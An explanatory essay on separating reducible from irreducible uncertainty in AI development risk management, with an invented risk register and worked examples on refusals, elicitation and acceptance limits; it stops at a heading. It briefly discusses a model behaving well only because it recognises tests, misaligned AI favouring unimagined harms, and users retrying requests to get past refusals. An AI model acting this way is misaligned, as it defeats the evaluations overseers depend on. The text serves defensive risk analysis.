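# Reducible and irreducible uncertainty in the risk management of AI development programmes

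## Two kinds of uncertainty and why a programme separates them

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong, judging how likely and how serious it would be, and deciding what to do about it. A company that develops advanced AI models must decide whether to train a bigger model, whether to let its own staff use it and whether to release it, and each time there is much about the model that nobody yet knows. The company could find out some of it before deciding, if it spends the time and money. The rest will still be unknown when it decides, and it has to allow for that by widening its safety margin, strengthening safeguards, giving fewer people access or not going ahead.

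Engineers distinguish between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. *Epistemic*, or reducible, uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and further evidence could narrow it. *Aleatory*, or irreducible, uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a game of dice) is the variation that remains, within a given model of the situation, however much anyone learns.

### What "risk" means

Risk analysts have never agreed on a single definition of risk. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the newly formed Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee to define the word. After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it.

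One definition has nonetheless held up well in quantitative work, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still builds on it. It comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who argued that anyone asking about a risk is asking three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole list of triplets:

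R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

One entry on an AI developer's list might be that a criminal group uses a released model to break into hospital computers, with the probability of this happening in the coming year and an estimate of how many hospitals would close and for how long.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula "probability times consequence". It gives a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same score as the certain loss of one life, and few people would regard those as the same risk. They preferred to keep the two numbers separate and draw a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

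A list of scenarios can include only those its writers thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the large American analysis of nuclear accidents published in 1975, worried about the scenarios its analysts had missed. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an "other" category for everything not yet thought of, and by estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. Decades of operation without a surprise are real evidence that such scenarios are rare, but a few months with a new kind of AI model reduce the uncertainty only slightly.

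The main rival definition comes from *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard, known as ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad. Kaplan and Garrick describe an heir who does not yet know whether he will receive one million dollars or two. They say he faces uncertainty but no risk, since he stands to lose nothing. Under the ISO definition he may well face risk, because the sum could differ from what he expected and planned for.

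The narrower definition is more useful for harm to the public, because a company can meet all its own objectives while people outside it are harmed. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that ISO 31000 deals mainly with risks to an organisation, whereas the risks of advanced AI reach well beyond the developer.

The US Government Accountability Office uses the same words differently again. In *Schedule Uncertainty and Risk*, part of its scheduling guidance, "risk" covers what analysts can quantify and "uncertainty" covers what they cannot. This use of "uncertainty" is close to what other writers call *deep uncertainty*, where nobody can list all the possible outcomes or defend any probabilities for them.

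### The coin

Suppose a stranger offers a bet on a coin that may be biased. Anyone can estimate the bias as precisely as needed by tossing the coin enough times and counting the heads, so uncertainty about the bias is reducible. If the coin turns out to be fair, uncertainty about whether the next toss will come up heads is irreducible, because more tosses would not help to predict it.

The uncertainty about a coin toss is irreducible for someone who only counts heads and tails. A physicist who could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb might predict the result better. This is why the definition includes the words "within a given model". In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) tie the label to whether the person building the model sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. This basis for the classification has attracted some dispute.

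Kaplan and Garrick used the coin to separate two ideas that share the name "probability". A *frequency* is the share of heads in a long run of tosses. It is a fact about the coin, and one could measure it. A *probability*, in their usage, expresses a state of knowledge. Someone who has not yet tossed the coin can describe what they know as a curve over all the possible frequencies, high where a frequency seems plausible and low where it does not. The probability of heads on the next toss is then the average of those frequencies, weighted by the curve:

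P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

where φ is the frequency of heads and p(φ) is the height of the curve at that frequency.

A curve showing how likely each possible bias of a coin is contains more information than the single probability of heads. Suppose one coin has come up heads in half of ten thousand tosses, and another is untested and may be weighted, with no indication of which side. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both coins, so a gambler should accept the same odds on either. But more tosses of the first coin would reveal almost nothing new, while a few dozen tosses of the second could change which odds the gambler should accept. A programme that records only this probability loses the information it needs to decide what to investigate next.

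Engineers make the same distinction. Training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use a safety relief valve as an example. The number of times a particular valve will operate before it fails is an aleatory uncertainty, while the true failure rate of such valves is an epistemic one. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) use the example of wind on a building. Engineers use past records to describe how the wind varies, and a longer record improves the description but doesn't make the wind vary less. Most real quantities involve both kinds of uncertainty, and Li and colleagues complain that engineers still blend the two in their calculations, which can bias the result.

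### Learn or reserve

As a working rule, project managers address reducible uncertainty through *buy-down*, which is planned work, such as a test or a prototype, that narrows an unknown or lowers the risk it causes. For irreducible uncertainty, they hold *margin*, which is time, money or distance from a limit that the programme keeps in reserve.

Both halves of the rule come from engineering risk analysis. A report on safety margin analysis by PNNL, a US government laboratory, describes a general consensus among risk analysts that aleatory uncertainty is random variability inherent in a system and that further research can, in principle, reduce epistemic uncertainty. If so, a margin that covers both kinds is larger than it would need to be after some research, and the engineer can compare the cost of the research with the cost of the larger margin.

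Li and colleagues recommend using sensitivity analysis to direct data collection towards the quantities that matter most. Their simplest case is a structure with an average strength of 50 units (standard deviation 10) and an average load of 20 (standard deviation 4). The structure fails when load exceeds strength, with a probability of about 0.27 per cent if the engineer has the averages right. If the true average strength is 10 per cent lower, the same formula gives about 1.0 per cent; if the true average load is 10 per cent higher, it gives about 0.47 per cent. An engineer who is equally unsure of both averages, in percentage terms, should therefore test the material before studying the load.

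Guidance on large public programmes applies the same idea to budgets and contracts. *Managing uncertainty* (2023), a guide from the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, says that some uncertainties "can be reduced with time and research". For example, a team building a railway can reduce its uncertainty about ground conditions and the cost of materials by surveying the ground and collecting prices. Other uncertainties are outside the team's control, such as the demand for train travel decades ahead, or a pandemic. For those, the National Audit Office recommends building in phases, writing flexible contracts and preparing contingency plans for plausible alternative futures.

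The railway example also shows where the rule is too simple. The National Audit Office sensibly lists contingency funding among the measures for uncertainties that the team *can* investigate, because a survey may miss something and digging has to start on a set date. Demand in thirty years is not much like a coin toss, because nobody has records of enough comparable railways in comparable futures to estimate a frequency. Reserving a fixed percentage of the budget is a poor response to that uncertainty, and flexibility or a pause may work better. The guide rests on the National Audit Office's own audits of government programmes, which are good evidence of how programmes go wrong but do not test whether programmes that apply the rule do better than those that ignore it.

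The date of the decision matters as much as the kind of uncertainty. A question that research could settle in three years is reducible in principle, but a programme that must decide in three months still has to hold margin against it. Even when there is time for a test, it is not worth paying for if the programme would make the same decision whatever the result. The National Audit Office's advice on the UK's plan for net zero emissions comes close to a procedure for handling these questions: identify which elements are uncertain, plan how to reduce the uncertainty, make named people responsible, and set a timetable for the key decisions. A programme can record the answers in an *uncertainty register*, which lists each unknown with its kind, its owner, the planned response and the decision it affects.

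A programme can also restructure a decision so that it can learn more before committing fully. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide from the US National Academies, recommends splitting up a decision when risk or uncertainty is especially high, by deciding what the existing data will support, gathering new information, and then deciding the next part. For example, a company that offers a product to a hundred customers before offering it to everyone can partly answer a question it would otherwise have had to cover with margin.

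### Less uncertainty is not less risk

The term "buy-down" covers both learning, which reduces uncertainty, and protection, which reduces risk. The two are easy to confuse, but a programme may do either without the other, and learning can raise the estimated risk.

Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles whose enemies put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked beforehand whether reaching in for his mail was risky, he would have said no. An observer who knew about the snake would have been less uncertain than the man but would have rated the risk very high.

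The coin example shows the same result in numbers. A player will lose £100 if the next toss is heads. She starts by treating every possible bias as equally plausible, so her probability of losing is 50 per cent. She then tosses the coin 100 times for practice and sees 70 heads. Using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she now puts her probability of losing at just under 70 per cent. The spread of her estimate of the bias (its standard deviation) has fallen from 0.29 to about 0.05. The practice tosses have reduced her uncertainty about the bias but raised her estimated probability of losing.

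The same happens with budgets. A chart in GAO's *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* shows the range of possible costs for a typical programme narrowing as the requirements become clearer, while the estimate itself rises. The chart is an illustration without data behind it, but the reason for the rise is clear enough, since detailed requirements tend to include things that the early sketch left out.

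Safeguards can reduce a risk without reducing the uncertainty behind it. Kaplan and Garrick compare crossing the ocean in a rowboat with crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. The liner's passengers know no more about the next storm than the rower does, and the storm is just as random for them, but their risk is small. Kaplan and Garrick loosely express risk as hazard divided by safeguards, and conclude that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Similarly, a player who has to bet on a fair coin can halve her possible loss by halving her stake. "Irreducible" describes the randomness and not the danger, so classing a risk as irreducible is no reason for a programme to stop trying to reduce it.

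Knowledge lowers risk only when people act on it. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness itself as a safeguard, since a driver who knows of a hole in the road around the corner is at less risk than one who does not. However, her risk is lower only because she will slow down. If she keeps her speed, she can predict the crash more accurately but is no less likely to have it. Similarly, a programme manager who counts completed tests as risk removed will report progress when a test uncovers a serious danger, even if nobody has acted on it yet.

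### An AI development programme

An AI developer's programme includes training, testing, internal use and release, and these stages often overlap. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well on very large amounts of data. The developer then tests what the model can do. The developer's staff may use the model for months before customers get access, for instance to write software, so people can be exposed to harm well before release.

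Many developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which their own frameworks require stronger safeguards. An example is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a weapon. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out harmful answers, limiting who may use the model, and protecting it from theft.

An AI model's performance involves both kinds of uncertainty, much as a coin toss does. A model that attempts the same task several times may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Testing can measure its success rate over many attempts, which is like the coin's bias. Whether it succeeds on the next attempt is uncertain in the same way as the next toss.

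Touzet and colleagues judge that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, the kind that further work can reduce, because there is little historical data, the analysis of AI risk has large gaps, and outside researchers often lack access to the models. Even developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, since training produces that logic and no engineer designs it part by part. Touzet and colleagues still expect much of the uncertainty to persist for as long as companies build models in the present way. Methods for reading a model's inner workings have had limited success, and behaviour in a laboratory is weak evidence of behaviour among millions of users. Their argument rests on how the systems are made, not on a measurement. If they are right, an AI developer needs margin mainly against things that somebody could in principle find out.

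They also warn that capability tests measure a source of risk, not risk itself, just as the ocean is a hazard whether or not anyone sails on it. A high score on a test of hacking skill is one input to Kaplan and Garrick's list. Someone still has to work out who would use the skill, against whom, past which defences, and with what damage.

Standard risk management arranges this work in five stages, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, apply them to the most advanced general-purpose models:

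- **Planning** sets the scope and objectives, and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
- **Identification** finds the sources of risk, the events that could follow from them, the existing controls and the possible consequences.
- **Analysis** gathers information and estimates likelihood and severity.
- **Evaluation** compares the estimates with the criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer may present its evidence at this stage as a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.
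- **Mitigation** reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

The sequence follows ISO 31000 closely, but Ziosi and colleagues call the last stage "mitigation" instead of ISO's "treatment", because treatment also covers transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it, and neither makes anyone safer. Learning happens mostly in identification and analysis, and protection mostly in mitigation, but each affects the other. A new filter, for example, changes the likelihoods of the listed risks. It also adds uncertainty about how well it withstands people trying to get past it, so the analysts have to test again.

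## Sorting a programme's uncertainties

A programme's first list of unknowns usually mixes different kinds of uncertainty. "We don't know how well the model can write malicious software" may mean that nobody has run the test yet, that the test will take longer than the schedule allows, or that the answer depends on tools that hackers have not yet built. Each case needs a different plan, so the team has to sort the list before spending time or money on it.

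### The sorting test

For each unknown, the team asks four questions:

1. Which decision does it affect?
2. What evidence would narrow it?
3. Can that evidence arrive before the decision?
4. What would the evidence cost?

The decision comes first because it supplies the date, which the team needs to answer the third question. To answer the fourth, the team can compare the price of a test with the loss it might prevent. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a flaw that would cost £5 million, and a test would reliably find it in time for a cheap repair. The test is then worth up to £500,000.

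The answers put each unknown into one of four groups:

- *Reducible in time.* Useful evidence can arrive before the decision at a price worth paying. The team schedules a buy-down, such as a test.
- *Reducible but too late.* Someone could obtain the evidence, but only after the decision or at too high a price. The team holds margin or moves the decision.
- *Irreducible.* No evidence would narrow the variation within the team's model of the situation, but the team can estimate how wide it is and choose margin and safeguards to match.
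- *Deeply uncertain.* A margin calculated without a full list of outcomes or defensible probabilities would have no sound basis, so the team relies on measures that help whatever happens, such as giving few people access, keeping the power to withdraw the model, or not proceeding.

If an unknown is both too late and deeply uncertain, the team should treat it as deeply uncertain, because the team cannot work out how much margin would be enough.

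Economists distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that both belong in the last group. In Knightian uncertainty, which Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. In what John Kay and Mervyn King (2020) call "radical uncertainty", people cannot even think of all the relevant events. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that anyone assessing the most advanced AI faces both. A risk register can include events whose probabilities are unknown, but not events that nobody has thought of.

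### A register for an invented programme

Suppose a company will train a new model from January to April. It must decide before training starts how strongly to protect the model from theft, because the stronger protection takes four months to build. From May its staff will use the model under restrictions, and in July the company will decide whether to release it to the public.

The team lists six unknowns: how capable the model will be at the end of training, how complete the *elicitation* will be (the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test), how much the model's refusals vary from one run to the next, what attackers will choose to do, when a rival will release its model, and whether good conduct in tests will carry over to use. After the sorting test, only the rival's release date remains a single entry. The team splits each of the other five because its parts belong in different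 groups. The company and the costs in this example are invented.

| Unknown | Decision | Evidence, arrival and cost | Group | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of ability to expect | Security, January | Tests on smaller models; December; £200,000 | Reducible in time | Run the tests |
| Where in that range the finished model falls | Security, January | Tests on the finished model; May | Reducible but too late | Build protection for the top of the range |
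| Ability that known techniques bring out | Release, July | Specialist testers; June; £400,000 | Reducible in time | Hire the testers |
| Ability that later techniques will bring out | Release, July | None to buy | Deeply uncertain | Stay well below the capability threshold; retest after release |
| Average rate of refusal | Release, July | Thousands of repeated requests; May; £10,000 | Reducible in time | Run the requests |
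| Whether the model refuses on a given attempt | Release, July | None to buy | Irreducible | Add a filter; limit retries |
| Success of known attacks | Release, July | Paid attackers; June; £300,000 | Reducible in time | Hire the attackers |
| Attacks that nobody has tried | Release, July | None to buy | Deeply uncertain | Restrict access; keep the power to withdraw |
| Rival's release date | Release, July | The rival's announcement; date unknown | Deeply uncertain | Fix the evidence for release in advance |
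| Conduct in staff's work | Release, July | Records of use; May to July; £50,000 | Reducible in time | Review the records weekly |
| Conduct with the public's requests | Release, July | Records of public use; from August | Reducible but too late | Release to a few hundred customers first |
| Whether the model behaves well because it recognises tests | Release, July | Research; no reliable answer by July | Deeply uncertain | Monitor use; limit what the model may do unsupervised |

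Uncertainty about the model's final ability belongs in different groups for different decisions. The company can test the finished model in July, but in January it has only smaller models and past trends to go on. The uncertainty is therefore reducible in time for the release decision but too late for the security decision.

A company can reduce only part of its uncertainty about elicitation with present knowledge. It can pay specialists to try every technique they know, but users may find better ones after release. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, give the example of prompting models to write out their reasoning step by step, which brought out abilities people had thought the models lacked. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and the paper criticises several companies for treating it as a measure of true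 ability.

Uncertainty about whether a model will refuse a request comes from both chance and missing knowledge, a mixture that Li and colleagues, writing about engineering, describe as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". Suppose testers send the model one dangerous request 1,000 times and it complies 20 times. The estimated rate of compliance is 2 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. With 10,000 attempts the standard error would fall to about 0.14 points, but the outcome of each attempt would still depend on chance. A persistent user can take advantage of this by repeating the request. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. More testing would make that figure more accurate, but lowering it requires something like a limit on retries.

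Splitting the entry also prevents a mistake in adding up the harm. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that missing knowledge can make random events depend on one another, and that analysts who misclassify the uncertainty may overlook this. Suppose the company has hardly tested a certain request, and thinks it equally likely that the model never complies with it or complies 4 per cent of the time. The chance of compliance on any one attempt is again 2 per cent. Over a million attempts, a model with a known rate of 2 per cent would comply about 20,000 times, give or take a few hundred. The untested model would comply either never or about 40,000 times. Random variation largely averages out over many users, but a mistake about the rate affects all of them.

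Attackers adapt to the defences they meet, so past frequencies are a poor guide to their choices, even if those choices may look random from outside. Realistic exercises help up to a point. Carpenter and colleagues discuss one published in 2024 by RAND, an American research organisation, in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to the plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have chosen a deadlier weapon, or found other ways to do harm with the model. The exercise cannot answer either question, because it tested only what those teams planned with a model of that time.

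The uncertainty about the rival's date is Knightian. The company can list the possible dates but cannot assign them reliable probabilities, because the rival has released few models and may change its plans when it learns of the company's. The company can still make the date matter less by deciding in advance what evidence a release requires and keeping to that whatever the rival does.

The uncertainty about whether the model's good conduct in tests will carry over to use has three parts. Records of the staff's work will show how the model behaves outside the tests and give a rough range for what the public will experience. The public will ask for more varied things, though, and only public use can show how the model handles them. Releasing the model to a few hundred customers first would supply some of that evidence early. Touzet and colleagues add that laboratory results give little certainty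 about how AI systems will interact with one another, and these interactions may not appear in the staff's work or a small release. The third part, whether the model behaves well only because it recognises a test, is the hardest to study because the doubt extends to the tests themselves.

### The label depends on the model

The third group in the sorting test includes an important qualification, "within the team's model of the situation". Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen base the label on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty, so two competent engineers can label the same unknown differently.

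Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Collecting more data does not remove the error, so an engineer who considers only straight lines calls it irreducible, even though fitting a curve would remove much of it. They list seven schools of thought on reducible and irreducible uncertainty, and find that their definitions conflict even in toy examples.

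The label can also change over time. Kirchhof and colleagues apply Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's reasoning to a chatbot whose user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but does not name a country. The chatbot's uncertainty is reducible as long as it can ask which country the user means. Once it stops asking and answers, the remaining uncertainty counts as irreducible until it has another question to ask. On this account, the label is the modeller's choice and serves to tell other people which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

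A programme can use these labels without a theory of chance, because it only needs to agree on what to study before July. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the sorting on practical grounds, because within a given model it makes clear which uncertainties somebody could reduce. The team should write the model and the decision date beside each label, and sort the entry again if either changes.

PNNL reports that some analysts consider an ambiguous label unimportant if it does not affect what a study offers the decision-maker, and its own analysts set out to check whether their findings held under different labels. A team can do the same by planning for a disputed entry first as reducible and then as irreducible, and debating the label only if the two plans differ. This could save a lot of effort. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviewed a method for assessing earthquake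 hazard that keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout, and concluded that much, if not most, of the effort in any such study would go into handling uncertainty.

### Randomness in a model's answers

A language model's answers are a good test case because the developer controls part of their randomness. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and a program draws one at random. If the developer sets the program to always take the most likely one, the same request will get nearly the same answer every time. Variation between runs is therefore irreducible for a user who cannot change the setting, but not for the developer. According to *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024), the variety of methods developers use to choose words makes the random part of the uncertainty harder to measure.

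A model can still be unsafe when its random sampling is fixed. It may always refuse one wording of a request but comply when the user changes a few words, and the developer has to find out which changes have this effect.

Researchers often divide a model's uncertainty about an answer with a formula:

H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

H is entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers y, and θ is one of the candidate models that fit the data. E[H(y | θ)] is the average entropy of the candidates' predictions, which counts as aleatory uncertainty. I(y; θ), the mutual information, measures how much the candidates disagree and counts as epistemic uncertainty.

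If two equally plausible models answer a yes-or-no question, and one gives yes a probability of 100% while the other gives it 0%, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it epistemic. A single model that gives yes a probability of 50% also has 1 bit of entropy, but the formula counts all of it as aleatory because there is no second model to compare it with.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the problem for a model in use. Treating the one deployed model as the only candidate sets the epistemic term to zero, even when the model lacks a fact. The remedy for inconsistent answers about whether a chemical is toxic is to look the chemical up, while an ambiguous request calls for asking the user what they meant.

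Software that estimates both reducible and irreducible uncertainty does not reliably separate the two. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison of many such methods in which the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Such estimates give a team little help in deciding which kind of uncertainty it has.

These studies are about a model's uncertainty over its own answers, but a company can make the same mistake about its model by attributing every unexplained failure to chance. An average compliance rate of 2 per cent could come from a model that complies 40 per cent of the time with one wording in twenty and never with the rest. Testers should check whether the failures cluster in a particular language, topic or style of request before anyone classes the variation in refusals as irreducible.

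### Unknowns that nobody has listed

The sorting test works only on unknowns that somebody has written down. Collman and colleagues object that a list of dangers and warning signs for advanced AI cannot be complete. They wrote for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, though they do not speak for all of MIRI.

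They argue that a bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, and that bridge builders can estimate the worst case reasonably well. Developers of the most advanced AI do not know the limits of the harm they could cause. Developers can gather clever people to imagine disasters and work out an early sign of each, but the list will miss some disasters, and tests may fail to detect the early signs of those it includes.

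In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind based its capability thresholds on the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable paths. Collman and colleagues doubt that such a minimal set exists, and one of their examples is biological weapons. Practical knowledge of biology might be enough to let a model develop a dangerous pathogen, but so might a strong general ability to learn new skills, or skill at long-term planning and delegation, so a company that monitors only knowledge of biology could miss the danger.

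They compare the developer to someone walking through a minefield, who must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they cannot yet detect. In the five company frameworks they reviewed, from December 2023 to March 2025, they found little provision for risks that nobody can yet detect. Their verdicts on particular companies may be out of date, but the argument about lists still holds, because checking the items on a list cannot show that nothing is missing from it.

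Their remedy is harder to carry out. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including the risk from unknown causes, and to halt if it exceeds the expected benefits. A developer that does not know the bounds has little basis for such an estimate. Collman and colleagues reply that an honest assessment would then contain high uncertainty, and that publishing it would at least let others criticise it.

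Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to shrink the unlisted part. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. In their procedure, one group writes a detailed story of a disaster, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these figures with estimates for observed events, publish the result and commission another story. Their precedent is an American terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that had never happened, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

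Their core calculation takes a kind of disaster that happens on average λ times a year and costs ξ each time, giving an expected loss of λξ a year. An analyst who does not speculate systematically still identifies a share π of the imagined disasters, and so misses (1 − π)λξ of the expected loss. For a disaster expected once in fifty years at a cost of £5 billion, the expected loss is £100 million a year. An analyst with π = 0.3 would underestimate it by £70 million.

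This calculation measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the truth. Nobody can check an estimate for a disaster that has never happened, and the model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the procedure on AI, and say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it has value. Separating the two groups is sensible in any case, because a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem likely, and people who did not write it are freer to doubt it.

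The proposal partly answers the objection. Each new story describes an event nobody had imagined, which a programme can then enter in its register and watch for. But the risk that nobody has imagined stays outside the calculation. Carpenter and colleagues take this remaining risk as given, and concede that people who speculate a great deal may grow overconfident and underestimate it. They also suggest keeping some of the stories secret, because a misaligned AI system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might favour harmful actions that humans had not imagined.

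A programme can roughly estimate how many scenarios its list is missing by having two teams write lists separately. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios, the other lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 per cent, so its 40 scenarios may be about 40 per cent of a total near 100. The two lists together contain only 58. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. But teams with similar training tend to miss the same scenarios, so the true total is probably higher, and the method cannot count scenarios neither team could imagine. The register therefore needs a permanent entry for unlisted dangers, with responses that do not depend on predicting the cause.

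### Two ways to misuse the labels

A manager who calls a question irreducible avoids the work of studying it. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that modellers may label an uncertainty aleatory, or irreducible, decide it is not worth trying to reduce, and so miss the better data or richer model that would have reduced it.

A precise figure from an expert can have the same effect, because "a 1 per cent chance of failure" sounds like the odds of a dice roll. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that experts have been wrong before, and that for everyone else the possibility that they are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. The team should give that possibility its own entry, since a second expert or a test could reduce it.

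Collman and colleagues describe a related case. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company believed the ability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic disclosed this and said it was consulting experts. It did not call the question irreducible, so treating this as an example of the misuse is an interpretation. The practical result is similar, though, because the commitments provide no margin for a danger they leave out either. Collman and colleagues argue that only a well-supported claim that the risk is small would justify the omission. A team can discourage the misuse by asking anyone who writes "irreducible" to name the model of the situation they have in mind, the best study they considered and what it would have cost.

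The opposite misuse is to call a question reducible and go ahead on the promise of later research. The question may be reducible, but the promised research offers no protection until it is done. In its framework of December 2023, OpenAI committed to identifying and tracking unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge". Collman and colleagues reply that protection has to be in place before these risks emerge. They also doubt that experiments on present models can reveal much about substantially more capable ones. If they are right, some questions that look reducible will not be settled before the decisions that depend on them.

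A company that cannot afford to wait is especially likely to rely on such a promise. Collman and colleagues observe that Anthropic removed from its policy a commitment to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training if necessary. Without the finances to pause, a company whose safety research runs late has a strong financial reason to proceed without the results.

Each reducible entry therefore needs a date, an owner, a budget and a rule for what to do if the evidence does not arrive. If the paid attackers in the invented programme have not finished by July, the company should assume that the known attacks work, and postpone the release or limit it to customers whose use it can monitor closely. If the team already knows in January that the attackers cannot finish by July, it should class the entry as too late and plan the margin from the start.

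## Setting acceptable limits and safety margins

Even if the invented company filled in every line of its register, it would have no way to decide in July, because nobody has settled how much risk is too much. It needs an *acceptance limit*, which is a level of risk, set in advance, above which the programme may not proceed. It also needs a margin below the limit, because its estimate of the risk will be wrong by an unknown amount.

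### Why the limit comes before the results

Ziosi and colleagues describe a sequence in which a developer sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the model. Suppose the invented company skips this step, and in July the paid attackers get past the safeguards in 1.4 per cent of attempts. By then the company has spent six months and a great deal of money, and customers are waiting. Even without any dishonesty, a limit of 2 per cent will look reasonable to most people in the meeting, though the same people might have chosen 1 per cent in January.

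*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons for stating limits in writing. A company that states no limit still implies one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot easily examine it. A written limit also lets outsiders notice when the company weakens it. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it removed the thresholds from the final version. The order of events does not show why xAI removed them, but outsiders could raise the question only because they had the draft to compare.

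Setting a limit before testing also determines how much testing the company needs to do. If the limit on successful attacks is 1 per cent, about 300 independent attempts with no successes would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is lower. A limit of 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 attempts. A company that chooses its limit after testing may find that it ran too few tests to know whether the model meets that limit.

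### Harm, capability and marginal risk

The most direct kind of limit sets a maximum probability of harm above a stated size over a stated period. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, gives an example in its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The example, taken from another proposed framework, allows at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

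Stelling and colleagues found no company that sets a limit of this kind. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figure is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept.

A company that sets a limit on harm must also decide beforehand which estimate to compare with it, because the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the limit is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year, and the analysts' best estimate is 0.5 per cent, but they consider anything from 0.1 to 4 per cent plausible. The company meets the limit if it uses the best estimate and exceeds it if it uses the top of the range. The risks allowed under separate limits also add up. If ten independent disasters each have a 1 per cent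 chance of happening in a year, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10 per cent.

Most developers use a capability threshold as a proxy for risk, because they can test what a model does more easily than they can estimate how many deaths it might cause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain such thresholds. One threshold in METR's template is the ability to solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

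Such a threshold leaves the amount of harm uncertain, and METR cautions that test scores do not map clearly onto real-world harm. The relation between scores and harm can also change while the model stays the same, for instance if attackers become more skilled or bringing out the model's abilities takes fewer resources. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies they studied made little or no provision for monitoring such changes. Many thresholds are also vague. For example, a company that promises to act on "meaningful uplift" to attackers commits itself to little unless it defines "meaningful".

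The third form of limit concerns *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to that already posed by rival models, search engines and textbooks. In its policy of May 2025, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a comparably dangerous model without them, because its own addition to the risk would be small. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Meta counts a model as over its limit only if the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe.

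There is a sensible argument for this, because if criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, a company that blocks the same requests mostly inconveniences its honest customers. But it is hard to know what attackers would have achieved without the new model, and this approach sets no ceiling on total risk. If the existing risk is 1 per cent a year and each new model may add up to a tenth of the current risk, the risk could reach 2.6 per cent after ten releases, even if every company kept to its limit. Stelling and colleagues warn that comparisons with competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

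### The European Code of Practice

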